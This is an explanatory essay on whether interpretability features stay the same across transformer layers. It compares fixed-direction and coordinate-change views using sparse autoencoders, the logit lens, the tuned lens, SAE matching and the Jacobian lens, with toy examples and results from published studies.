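# When a feature stays the same across the layers of a neural network

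## What a layer passes on, and two senses of persistence

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The model cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of similar layers, often several dozen, each of which changes the numbers a little. From the final lists, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The numbers in between result from training and aren't chosen by engineers, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what they stand for and how the model uses them.

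Much of that work looks for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. A researcher usually finds a feature at one layer, and something very similar tends to appear at the next. It is natural to speak of "the same feature" at layers 10, 11 and 20, but the phrase can mean several things. The network might use one direction in its internal space at every layer, or different directions connected by a fixed translation. Some methods test whether two candidate features respond to the same inputs, and others test whether a single computation produced both. On another view, successive layers all refine an estimate of one quantity. These definitions give conflicting answers in real cases, and the conflict starts with what a transformer layer passes to the next.

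### The residual stream

Between layers the network keeps one vector for each token position, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the name residual stream for it. Write h_l for the vector as it enters layer l. The layer computes an output F_l from this vector and adds it:

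h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)

F_l has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from the streams of other positions (so F_l strictly depends on those as well), and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a block of simple units called neurons, transforms the vector at each position separately. Applying the equation repeatedly, back to the embedding h_0 that the network assigns to the token at the start, gives

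h_l = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + … + F_{l−1}(h_{l−1}).

The stream is a running total of the earlier layers' outputs and does no processing itself. "Reading" and "writing" are shorthand for linear operations on it. A component reads by taking dot products between its input weights and the stream, and writes by adding a multiple of its output weights to the stream.

Each layer rescales its copy of the stream to a standard size before using it. This step, called normalisation, does not rescale the stream itself. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token.

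The axes of this space have no special meaning. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. But the rotation would have to be the same at every layer, because the addition carries h_l over unchanged. The layers therefore share a frame, so the angle between a direction at layer 10 and a direction at layer 20 has a definite value.

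### Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers mostly look for features as directions in the stream, represented by unit vectors. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction φ, that the dot product of φ with h measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding a multiple of φ to h shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

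This view is usually paired with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents many more features than its stream has dimensions, so their directions can be nearly perpendicular but can't all be exactly so. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large models. If it is right, features interfere with one another. For example, if a layer writes a vector of length 5 for an unrelated feature, and that vector has a cosine of −0.1 with φ, the reading along φ falls by 0.5.

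For a concept that one can label in advance, the standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from h. To find features without labels, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds a layer's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. An encoder computes z = σ(W_in h + b_in), where σ sets negative values to zero, and a decoder produces the reconstruction ĥ = W_out z. In the basic version, training minimises

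‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the penalty λ‖z‖₁ pushes most entries of z to zero. Each entry is a latent. It has a row of encoder weights that detects something and a decoder direction that writes it back. The dictionary is typically several times larger than the stream, with few latents active on any one token, and researchers name a latent by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly.

An ordinary SAE covers one layer. If researchers train another SAE on the next layer, latent 4,071 in the first has no built-in relation to latent 4,071 in the second, so they have to choose a test for deciding which latents match.

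### What addition guarantees

Elhage and colleagues observe that information stays in the residual stream unless another layer deletes it. Deletion may be useful because the stream has limited space. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so in the middle of a 50-layer model the stream has to carry the outputs of about 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. A component could free some space by reading an old vector and writing its negative.

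Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, observed this in a small four-layer transformer. They measured how much of a written vector b remains in a later state a with the projection ratio, a·b / ‖b‖², which is 1 when b is fully present and 0 when the state has no component along it. They followed the output of one attention head in the first layer over 300 text samples. The ratio stayed close to 1 until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and removed about 90% of that output. When they hid the first-layer head's output from those six heads, the ratio after the third layer's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the erasure was a response to that output rather than a chance alignment of directions.

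That example is one head in a tiny model, but evidence from the weights suggests that writing along or against an existing direction is common. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared what MLP neurons read with what they write in 12 models. In every model, the median cosine between a neuron's linear input weights and its output weights was positive in the early layers, where neurons tend to add more of what they detect, and negative at the end, where they tend to remove it. Weights alone do not show how much of a particular vector survives on a real input, but these results make it unsafe to assume that early writes reach the last layer at full strength, or that any growth along a direction comes from the component that first wrote to it.

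A vector may survive intact but have no further effect. Whether a later component reads it depends on the product of the earlier component's output weights and the later component's input weights, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. If the subspace the earlier component writes to is perpendicular to the one the later component reads from, the vector doesn't directly affect the later component, however long it persists. Layers can therefore pass different information through separate subspaces. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, describes such low-rank channels between particular layers.

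Nor does survival fix the direction that an experimenter will find for the concept later on. A small example shows why.

### Two coordinates

Suppose the stream is at (1, 0) when a concept is present and at (0, 0) when it is absent. If the first coordinate is 1, the next layer adds (0, 0.55), which moves the state to (1, 0.55). The old component is unchanged, so its projection ratio is exactly 1 and a probe along (1, 0) separates the two cases as well as before.

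Now refit the probe at the later layer by the simplest recipe, taking the mean state with the concept minus the mean state without it. The result points along (1, 0.55). Its cosine with the old direction is 1/√(1 + 0.55²), or 0.88, which is an angle of about 29 degrees. The concept's direction has turned although the layer preserved everything it received. (Normalisation adds a wrinkle. The state has grown longer, so after rescaling to the old length a later layer sees the first coordinate at 0.88 of its former size.)

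In a variant, the layer adds the same (0, 0.55) but computes it from another source, such as evidence that an attention head brought over from an earlier sentence. On ordinary inputs the two networks pass through identical states, and the refitted probe turns by the same 29 degrees. But if we set the first coordinate to zero before the layer runs, the original network's layer adds nothing and leaves (0, 0), while the variant's layer still adds (0, 0.55). So we can't tell from the angle alone whether a layer is elaborating on an old signal or contributing a new one.

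Noise lets at least some probes detect the difference without intervention. Suppose both coordinates carry independent noise of equal size before the layer. In the original network, the layer copies the first coordinate's noise along with its signal, so the second coordinate adds no evidence to the first. A probe that corrects for correlated noise, such as linear discriminant analysis, then stays at (1, 0), while the difference of means turns. In the variant, the second coordinate does add evidence, so both probes turn towards it. Part of any measured turn may therefore come from how the probe is computed.

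Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues found in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) that feature directions also turn across the layers of real models. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) describes one way to measure how much of a later feature was already there, by encoding the stream after a layer with that layer's SAE, subtracting the MLP's output, encoding again, and comparing the results. In the two-coordinate case, with an MLP as the writer and a latent that reads along (1, 0.55), the latent's activation is 1.14 with the write and 0.88 without it, so 77% of it was present beforehand. The original network and the variant get the same score, though, because the subtraction removes the MLP's 0.55 regardless of where the MLP got it.

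### Persistence and cross-layer identity

"The feature is still there at layer 20" can mean two things. It can mean that, in a single run on a particular input, something layer 8 wrote to the residual stream is still there at layer 20. This is called persistence, and the projection ratio measures it fairly directly. The sentence can also mean that, in the network generally, a particular direction at layer 8 and a particular direction at layer 20 represent the same feature. This is called cross-layer identity, and establishing it takes more than one run.

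Either kind of persistence can occur without the other. A written vector may persist to the last layer even after every component has stopped reading it and the model has begun to represent the concept along a new direction. Conversely, a model may detect a blunt complaint by layer 8 but an ironic one only at layer 20. On the ironic one, layer 8 wrote nothing that could persist, but the directions for "this sentence is a complaint" at the two layers could still count as one feature because they stand for the same thing.

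Whether they do count depends on what we compare. Philosophers of cognitive science distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical or mathematical state that has the causal effects, from its content, what the state stands for. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) applies this distinction to language models. Harding splits the network at one layer, so that the layers below produce an activation vector and the layers above decode it. A single vector carries information only relative to some way of decoding it, so the natural vehicle is the whole pattern of activations over many inputs.

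Harding then proposes three criteria for saying that such a pattern represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. A successful probe shows only that the first criterion is met. To test the second, one has to remove the information, change the rest of the state as little as possible, and see whether performance drops. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that criteria tied to a task make representational claims less general, and rejects the requirement that error be possible. The first objection matters little when comparing layers, because one can hold the task fixed. A harder problem is that moving the cut up by one layer changes both the vehicle and the decoder. At the later layer, the part of the network that decodes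 (1, 0.55) is one layer shorter.

Two representations can have the same content but different vehicles. Lois Lane's concepts of Superman and Clark Kent refer to the same man but lead her to act quite differently. *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* uses this example to show why psychology needs to distinguish vehicles by their causal roles. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, the paper counts internal states as the same vehicle when the system processes them in the same way. By this test, the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 0.55) matters only to the extent that later components respond to it.

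Researchers must still decide how similar two patterns have to be to count as the same. Mace makes this point about neuroscience in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*. Neuroscientists re-identify a pattern of brain activity by smoothing away the differences they consider irrelevant, which Mace accepts as useful but not as proof that the patterns are real. In language models, a cosine threshold sets which differences to ignore. The two-coordinate example contains one direction at a threshold of 0.8 but two at 0.9.

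Usage in interpretability blurs the distinction between a property and the vehicle that represents it. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in a model's activation space. The vehicle is then the feature itself, so a new direction is almost by definition a new feature. If a feature is instead the property represented, a new direction may still represent the same feature, so a feature can outlast any one of its vehicles.

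### Why the answer matters

Someone who monitors a model with a probe may find that a probe refitted ten layers later points in a different direction. The angle between the two probes does not show whether the old one still works at the later layer. It works if the original component persists, but fails if later heads have erased that component, even though the model may still represent the concept.

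The effect of steering, which means adding a direction to the stream to change the model's behaviour, depends on what causes the later write. In the original network, adding (1, 0) before the layer yields the full later state (1, 0.55), because the layer adds the rest. In the variant, the same addition yields only (1, 0), which lacks half of the usual signature. Successful steering at one layer also doesn't show what else represents the concept. Barez and colleagues note that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be its only representation of refusal.

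The distinction matters most clearly in circuit diagrams, whose nodes are features and whose arrows show which feature causes which. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical case with two features present across five layers, which MLPs combine into a third from the middle layer onwards. With a separate SAE for each layer, the diagram has 13 nodes, and most of its arrows show a feature causing itself one layer later. With a crosscoder, a dictionary whose latents can span several layers, the diagram would ideally have three nodes. The smaller graph is much easier to read, but they warn that the causes it shows probably differ from those in the underlying model. An arrow from layer 1 to layer 10 leaves out whatever the layers between did to keep, rotate or rewrite the signal.

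## The view that a feature is one fixed direction

The simplest criterion for identifying a feature across layers is geometric. Directions at two layers represent the same feature if they are identical or close enough. If this is right, a researcher who finds a direction for French text at layer 10 can use it at layers 5 and 30 without refitting it.

The shared frame supports this view because a component in layer 20 reads only the running total, so equal contributions from layers 3 and 12 have the same effect on it. Suppose several layers can each detect that a text is in French, the early ones in obvious cases and the later ones in hard cases. If they all write along one direction, a later component needs only one set of input weights to pick up the concept, whichever layer detected it. If each layer used a new direction, the component would need more input weights, and the concept would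 take up more of a crowded stream.

A feature's direction also stays the same unless a layer writes something that turns it, and turning the feature's vector by 29 degrees at constant length requires writing a vector half as long as the original. In *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020) added an argument from training. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. If the penalty for a change of size c in one layer is c², the total penalty for spreading that change evenly over n layers is only c²/n. The argument concerns only what training tends to produce, since, as nostalgebraist notes, one could build a network that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotates its whole state at every layer.

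### The logit lens

The same post introduced the first popular test of the idea, the logit lens. In a model with L layers, the final scores for the vocabulary are

Norm(h_l + F_l + F_{l+1} + … + F_{L−1}) W_U,

where Norm is the last normalisation step and W_U is the unembedding. The lens drops everything that the remaining layers would have added:

LogitLens(h_l) = Norm(h_l) W_U.

Each column of W_U is a fixed direction for one token. At the last layer, a large component along the column for "dog" means the model predicts "dog". The lens works at layer 20 only if that direction already means roughly the same thing there.

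This worked on the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which has 48 layers and a stream of 1,600 numbers. Some very early layers gave nonsense, but the readings then moved through plausible wrong guesses towards the final answer. After "GPT-3, an", for example, the readings from intermediate layers included "enormous" and "massive". By the middle of the network, the model's final top choice usually ranked high among the 50,257 tokens, though not always first. nostalgebraist had trained nothing on those middle layers, so the results are evidence for a shared code, at least for features of the form "the next token is X".

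Features of the current token fit this view less well. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the lens decodes h_0 as the input token. After a single layer, the decoded output was already closer to the final output than to the input, though nostalgebraist had expected the input to fade gradually as the prediction took shape. In a text that called for repeating the word "plasma", the correct prediction appeared only in the last layers, so the model must have kept the word in some form that the lens did not show as a prediction. A later addition to the post made this less puzzling by reporting that input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is high for such a large vocabulary, and that the first "plasma" kept an especially strong trace.

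The lens did much worse on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that nostalgebraist found it failed on GPT-Neo, a family of open models. Nostalgebraist tried to fix this by keeping the model's last layer in the calculation, which helped only partly. In one example from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, even this extended lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction was often just the input token in more than half the layers.

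Belrose and colleagues also measured the lens's bias by comparing its average prediction over many texts with the average of the model's final predictions. For most layers of GPT-Neo, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. By comparison, the final outputs of a very small Pythia model and a much larger one differed by 0.0068 bits.

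Belrose and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to "representational drift", meaning that different layers may represent the same feature differently, which would count directly against a fixed direction. They also suggest that later layers may add roughly the same constant vector to every state. The lens leaves that constant out, so its readings can be badly wrong even if no feature has changed direction. The tuned lens, which fits an affine map for each layer, corrects for both problems, so its better predictions don't show which one mattered more. GPT-2 may also be unusually favourable to the plain lens. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the plain lens beat the newer Jacobian lens at 33 of the 34 layers tested in the small and medium versions.

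### Neighbouring states are nearly parallel

Another common argument for the view is that the stream hardly changes direction from one layer to the next. *Deja Vu* (2023) measured this in the OPT models. Apart from the first layer, a block's output was much shorter than the stream and nearly perpendicular to it, so the cosine between the stream before and after the block was close to 1. Even a perpendicular update a third as long as the stream leaves a cosine of 0.95. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) found cosines above 0.95 between some neighbouring later layers and labelled those layers idle.

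Such numbers are weak evidence about features. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found similarly high values throughout the Llama and Qwen models and attributed them to anisotropy, the tendency of a transformer's states to point in a similar direction. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding the same vector of length 5, perpendicular to each, to both raises their cosine similarity to 0.96.

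Subtracting the average state at each layer removes this effect. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, did this for six Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the mean cosine between neighbouring layers rose with model size. They had expected this because they reasoned that each layer of a larger model changes the stream less.

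Even a centred cosine compares whole states, so it can hide a large change in one feature. Suppose a state is the sum of 100 perpendicular features of equal strength. If one feature turns by 90 degrees into an unused direction and the rest stay the same, the cosine between the old and new states is 0.99. To study individual features, researchers have to decompose the states into them.

### One dictionary for all layers

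If features have fixed directions, a single dictionary should describe every layer. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, tried this on BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google. They pooled the vectors from all layers and wrote each one as

x = Φα + ε,

where the columns of Φ are the dictionary's directions, or "factors", α holds non-negative coefficients that are mostly zero, and ε is a small error. They justified the pooling by the stream's additive structure.

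Yun and colleagues averaged the 1,000 largest coefficients for each factor at each layer. These averages changed fairly smoothly with depth, and they concluded that a strong early feature persists to the last layer with gradually decreasing weight. The curves can't quite establish that, because the 1,000 words behind the average may be different at each layer. A factor could look steady on average while switching on and off for every individual word.

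Another difficulty is that the same direction can respond to different things at different layers. At the bottom of the network, factor 30 responds to the word "left" in all its senses. By layer 2 most of its strongest activations are for "left" as in "departed", and by layer 4 all of them are. At layer 4, a classifier given only the factor's activation picked out the verb "left" with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, against 96.3% for a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech. But at layer 0 the same direction did not separate the verb from the other senses at all.

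Yun and colleagues put numbers on this for ten other factors by checking how many of the 200 strongest activations at each layer fitted the pattern they had assigned to the factor. Five of the ten show the range:

| Pattern assigned to the factor | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit conversion in parentheses | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
| List of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
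| Years naming a football season | 0% | 100% | 85% | 95.5% |
| African names | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Time span in years | 97% | 95.5% | 96.5% | 95.5% |

The factors for African names and time spans fit the fixed-direction view, but the unit-conversion factor does not. In layers 4 and 6 it responds to parentheses and numbers, which are parts of the pattern it responds to in later layers. One can call this a single feature under development, but the property the direction stands for still changes, so a direction can stay the same across layers without representing the same thing.

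### Latents that fire at one layer at a time

Lawson and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Their multi-layer SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on the stream vectors from after every layer, each as a separate example. For each vector, it keeps only the 32 most active latents. They expected that if layer 4 writes a feature and no later layer removes it, the matching latent would switch on at layer 4 and stay on.

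To test it, they treated a latent's activations on one token as a distribution over layers. If latent j has activation z_j(t, l) on token t at layer l, then

P(l | t, j) = z_j(t, l) / Σ_m z_j(t, m).

For a single token, the variance of a latent's activity across layers is zero if the latent fires at only one layer. This variance was compared with the variance for the same latent after pooling all tokens. For example, a latent that fires equally at layers 3 to 9 on every token has a variance of 4 by either measure, so the ratio is 1. A latent that fires only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half has a pooled variance of 9 but a single-token variance of 0.

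Real latents were much more like the second kind. On average, the single-token variance was between 1% and 10% of the pooled variance, across Pythia models, GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The abstract describes the gap as about two orders of magnitude, which fits best with the 2024 version of the paper, where the figure for the Pythia models alone was about 1%. The pooled spread was large. The average latent's variance over layers was 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents together, and this share broadly rose with model size. (That trend depends on the measure. In the Pythia models, the share of layers at which a latent fired more than 10,000 times did not rise.)

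The same latent is often active at several layers across different tokens, but on any one token it tends to be active for only a few layers. This is evidence against the claim that a feature simply persists once it appears. It counts less strongly against the claim that the feature is the same direction at every layer, since the model could detect easy and subtle cases at different layers along one direction. Why the latent then switches off still needs explaining.

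Later layers may erase the component, or it may be competing with other components. The stream grows longer with depth, and the SAE standardises each vector before encoding it. A written component of length 5 is 10% of a stream of length 50 but only 2.5% of one of length 200, so it can drop out of the top 32 even if its own length hasn't changed. Lawson and colleagues suggest that growing updates may contribute.

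The two-coordinate example from earlier suggests a third mechanism. When the state moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.55), the SAE could keep its old latent on and add another for the second coordinate. It could also describe the new state with a single latent along (1, 0.55), which would leave a slot free for another latent. If the SAE used that single latent, the old one would switch off even though the vector it stood for was fully intact.

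If this happened often, the dictionary would contain many pairs of latents with cosines near 0.88. Lawson and colleagues looked for such near-copies by comparing their latents with random vectors and with a set of deliberately noisy duplicates, whose cosines clustered around 0.5. The real dictionaries had few pairs that similar. A latent's cosine with its nearest neighbour averaged only 0.28 in the smallest Pythia model and 0.18 in the 1.4-billion-parameter one. Slightly turned copies therefore can't explain most of the switching, though this check would not have detected copies that had turned much further.

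A latent can fire at two layers even if the feature's direction changed slightly between them. If the direction turned from (1, 0) to (1, 0.55), a single latent halfway between the two would be about 14.5 degrees from each and would miss only 6% of the squared length. The multi-layer SAEs left roughly 10% of the variance unexplained in the Pythia models, so a turn of this size could go undetected within that error.

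Lawson and colleagues also trained SAEs on single layers. In the smallest Pythia model, excluding its last layer, each of these SAEs left 7% to 14% of the variance unexplained on its own layer but 30% to 47% on an adjacent one. The multi-layer SAE left 7% to 14% unexplained on every layer. Some of the single-layer SAEs' extra error on adjacent layers may come from encoder settings that suit only one layer, or from features that the adjacent layer has and the training layer lacks. Still, a dictionary learned at one layer described adjacent layers poorly, even though the stream changes gradually. *Efficient Training of Sparse Autoencoders for Large Language Models via Layer Groups* (2024) shares each SAE across only a group of neighbouring layers, and uses the angles between the layers' states to measure how closely related they are.

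### Pairing up separate dictionaries

Researchers who already have one SAE per layer can look for shared directions by comparing the SAEs' decoder weights. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) argues that latents with similar meanings should have similar decoder directions because residual connections link the layers. It also identifies two weaknesses in this method: the organisation of the residual stream may shift over many layers, and comparing weights ignores the data that pass through the model.

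Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, turned this idea into a method called SAE Match. Let a_i be the decoder direction of latent i at one layer and b_j that of latent j at another. The method looks for the one-to-one pairing π that minimises

Σ_i ‖a_i − b_π(i)‖².

Each term expands to ‖a_i‖² + ‖b_π(i)‖² − 2 a_i·b_π(i). The squared lengths add up to the same total for every pairing of the latents, so the best pairing is the one with the largest sum of dot products. Finding it is a linear assignment problem, which standard solvers can handle without running any text through the model.

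They then added a step called parameter folding. In the SAEs they used, a latent stays at zero until its input exceeds a learned threshold θ. Folding multiplies the latent's decoder direction by θ and divides its encoder weights by θ, which sets every threshold to 1 without changing what the SAE reconstructs. The thresholds tend to grow with depth as the stream does, so SAE Match with folding compares scale as well as direction. For example, after folding, two latents with identical directions but thresholds of 2 and 4 are about as far apart as two latents with thresholds of 4 whose directions differ by 29 degrees.

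Balagansky and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with 26 layers, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents each. GPT-4o had already written a short description of each latent, and a smaller model judged whether the descriptions of matched latents meant the same thing. Folding improved the results, and closer pairs were more likely to have the same meaning. That supports the fixed-direction view, because the matching didn't use the descriptions. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

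Before layer 10, almost no matched pairs got the verdict "same". Balagansky and colleagues suspect the SAEs are responsible, because the average number of active latents varies widely in the early layers (from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3, for instance), and choosing SAEs with more similar averages improved reconstruction. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since the averages were already steady, between 69 and 73, from layer 6 to layer 9. Balagansky and colleagues also suggest that early latents may respond to mixtures of things that are hard to describe briefly.

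In another test, the researchers skipped a layer and used the matched latents to predict its output. From layer 10 onwards, this reduced the model's performance only slightly. But passing on the previous layer's reconstruction, with no matching, worked about as well in those layers and better in the lower ones. So the small drop mainly shows that a single late layer changes the stream only a little. The one-to-one rule is also a strong assumption, because it gives every latent a partner, even latents for concepts that first appear at the later layer. The researchers acknowledge that some features don't match this way.

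### Identity is transitive and similarity is not

Even with perfect dictionaries, treating features as the same when their similarity is above a threshold would leave a logical problem. If A is the same feature as B, and B is the same feature as C, then A has to be the same feature as C, but similarity above a threshold doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a direction turns by 29 degrees at each of three steps, always in the same plane. Every neighbouring pair has a cosine of 0.87 and passes a threshold of 0.8, but the cosines with the starting direction are 0.87, 0.53 and then 0.05. We would have to call each direction the same feature as the next, even though the first and last are almost perpendicular.

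The cosine falls the most when every turn is in the same plane and the same direction. If each turn is instead in a new random direction, the cosines roughly multiply, so the cosine after three steps is 0.67 rather than 0.05. But to guarantee a cosine of 0.8 between the first and last layers of a 26-layer model, each of the 25 turns would have to be less than about 1.5 degrees.

A version of this problem arises in practice with SAE Match. Balagansky and colleagues compared direct matches between distant layers with matches chained from one layer to the next. The two methods gave matches of similar quality over short distances, especially in later layers, but the chained matches got worse as the distance grew. A latent at layer 10 may therefore have one partner at layer 20 by direct matching and a different one by chaining, and the one-to-one rule doesn't allow both to be the same feature.

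A defender could insist on exact sameness, which is transitive, but hardly any measured directions would pass, if only because each SAE estimates its directions with some error. A more practical reply is to compare every layer with one reference direction instead of with its neighbour. The logit lens does this with the columns of the unembedding, and a shared dictionary does it with its latents. This avoids chains, but the result then depends on the choice of reference. In the example, with a threshold of 0.8, a reference at the first position includes the first two directions, while a reference at the second position includes the first three. The unembedding is a natural reference for features about the next token, but most other features have no obvious equivalent.

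One could also count two directions as the same feature whenever a chain of small steps connects them. That relation is transitive, but it gives up the idea that a feature is one fixed direction, since two almost perpendicular vectors could count as the same feature. In a crowded dictionary, small steps might also connect unrelated features.

A stronger reply is that the measured direction may have moved while the original vector stayed intact, as in the two-coordinate example. But additions alone rarely produce a chain as extreme as the one above. With the first coordinate held at 1, the second would have to grow to 0.55, then 1.6, then 19 to reach 29, 58 and 87 degrees. Unless the later writes are that large, a turn of 87 degrees means that something has removed most of the original vector, and a defender can then agree that the old feature has gone.

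### The two-coordinate example

If a feature is one fixed direction, then when the state moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.55), the feature along (1, 0) persists unchanged and a second feature along (0, 1) is added. The average state turns by 29 degrees, but neither feature turns, so no one has to choose a threshold for how far a feature can turn and still count as the same one.

The answer is the same for the variant, whose layer uses separate evidence. The answer also depends on dividing the later state along those two axes. Suppose a component in a later layer has unit-length input weights along (1, 0.55) and responds only to the weighted sum of the two coordinates. For that component, the two features are a single quantity. The directions alone don't show which description fits the network better.

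## The view that a feature survives a change of coordinates

On a second view of cross-layer identity, we have to convert directions at different layers before comparing them, just as we convert 20 °C to Fahrenheit to see that it is the same temperature as 68 °F. On this view, a direction at layer 10 and a direction at layer 20 represent the same feature if the right map from layer 10's space to layer 20's carries the first onto the second, whatever the angle between them.

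The best argument for this view comes from nostalgebraist's imaginary version of GPT-2, which rotates its whole state at every layer. It uses every concept that GPT-2 uses, at the same layers and for the same purposes. Yet the fixed-direction criterion implies that each layer discards the old features and creates new ones. A real residual stream could reach a similar result without large writes. To turn a feature's vector by 2 degrees, a layer has to write a vector only 3.5% as long, and 45 such turns in one plane add up to 90 degrees.

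Suppose a map T takes activations h at layer 10 to activations Th at layer 20. If a component at layer 10 writes along a direction a, the corresponding direction at layer 20 is Ta. A component at layer 20 with input weights w computes w·(Th), which equals (Tᵀw)·h, so its counterpart at layer 10 reads along Tᵀw. If T is a rotation, both methods pair the same directions, because Tᵀ is the inverse of T. For other maps, the two methods can pair different directions.

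### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens in 2023 to repair the logit lens. For each layer they insert a "translator" between the stream and the model's own final steps:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l).

The vector b_l adds the constant that the logit lens leaves out. The matrix A_l converts layer l's coordinates into those of the last layer. The model, including the unembedding, stays frozen.

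To train a translator, they run text through the model and compare the model's final prediction p with the lens's prediction q_l at each position. Training minimises the average of

KL(p ‖ q_l) = Σ_v p(v) log [p(v) / q_l(v)],

where v runs over the vocabulary. Each translator starts as the identity and takes 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Because the target is the model's own prediction and not the true next token, a translator gains nothing by learning more than the model knows.

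On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens and had much less bias towards particular tokens. It also gave readable predictions on GPT-Neo and BLOOM, where the logit lens had failed.

Belrose and colleagues then used the translators to see how quickly the coordinates change. They applied one layer's translator at another layer and measured the rise in prediction loss, which they call the transfer penalty. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the penalties were low, especially between nearby layers. They were lower where the two layers' states had similar covariance matrices, meaning that the states varied along similar directions (rank correlation −0.78). So if the coordinates change, they do so gradually. But the loss depends only on the next-token prediction, so a feature with little influence on that prediction could change direction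 a lot without raising the loss.

A translator might also rely on information that the model does not use. To check, the researchers searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They removed a direction by replacing a state's component along it with that component's average value. They then removed each direction from the states at layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and ran the later layers. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

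A further test on a smaller Pythia model replaced the state's components along the ten most influential directions with those from another text. The lens's and the model's predictions tended to shift in similar ways. The similarity was greater in later layers, and somewhat greater for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These tests show that the tuned lens depends on directions that the model uses, but not that the layer already contains what the lens outputs. Suppose layer 18 represents "Mars" and later layers use it to produce "red". A translator could learn the same association and output "red" directly from layer 18. Removing the Mars direction would then make "red" less likely in the outputs of both the lens and the model, so the lens would pass both tests.

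Researchers still use the tuned lens. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, trained a model whose internal units are meant to be readable, but found that the logit lens could not decode what they write in the middle layers. Using a tuned lens for each layer revealed the computation behind a prediction several layers earlier than the logit lens did. But in an exploratory check with one random seed, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses and found no sign of a significant effect on its results.

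### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured a map instead of training one. Suppose we change the state at layer l and position t slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final state at position t and, through attention, at later positions t'. For a small enough change this relationship is linear, and the Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, describes it. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, average the Jacobian over positions and over a thousand prompts:

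J_l = E[∂h_{final,t'} / ∂h_{l,t}], with t' ≥ t.

The Jacobian lens multiplies h_l by J_l and then applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding. If J_l is the identity, this is the logit lens.

Each token q has an unembedding direction w_q. Before normalisation, the token's score is w_q·(J_l h_l), which equals (J_lᵀw_q)·h_l, so J_lᵀw_q is the token's direction at layer l. The token "France" has one such direction at every layer, and on this view all of these directions together are one feature.

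Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over prompts to keep the part that holds across contexts. The Jacobian for one prompt also reflects how the model uses a concept in that particular prompt. Even after averaging, J_l isn't purely a translation between layers, because it includes effects on later positions, which a state can reach only through attention. Their qualitative results held up when they restricted J_l to the current position or to later ones.

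In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the network. Coherent content appeared about 38% of the way through the layers and continued to about 92%. After that, the lens mainly showed the next token.

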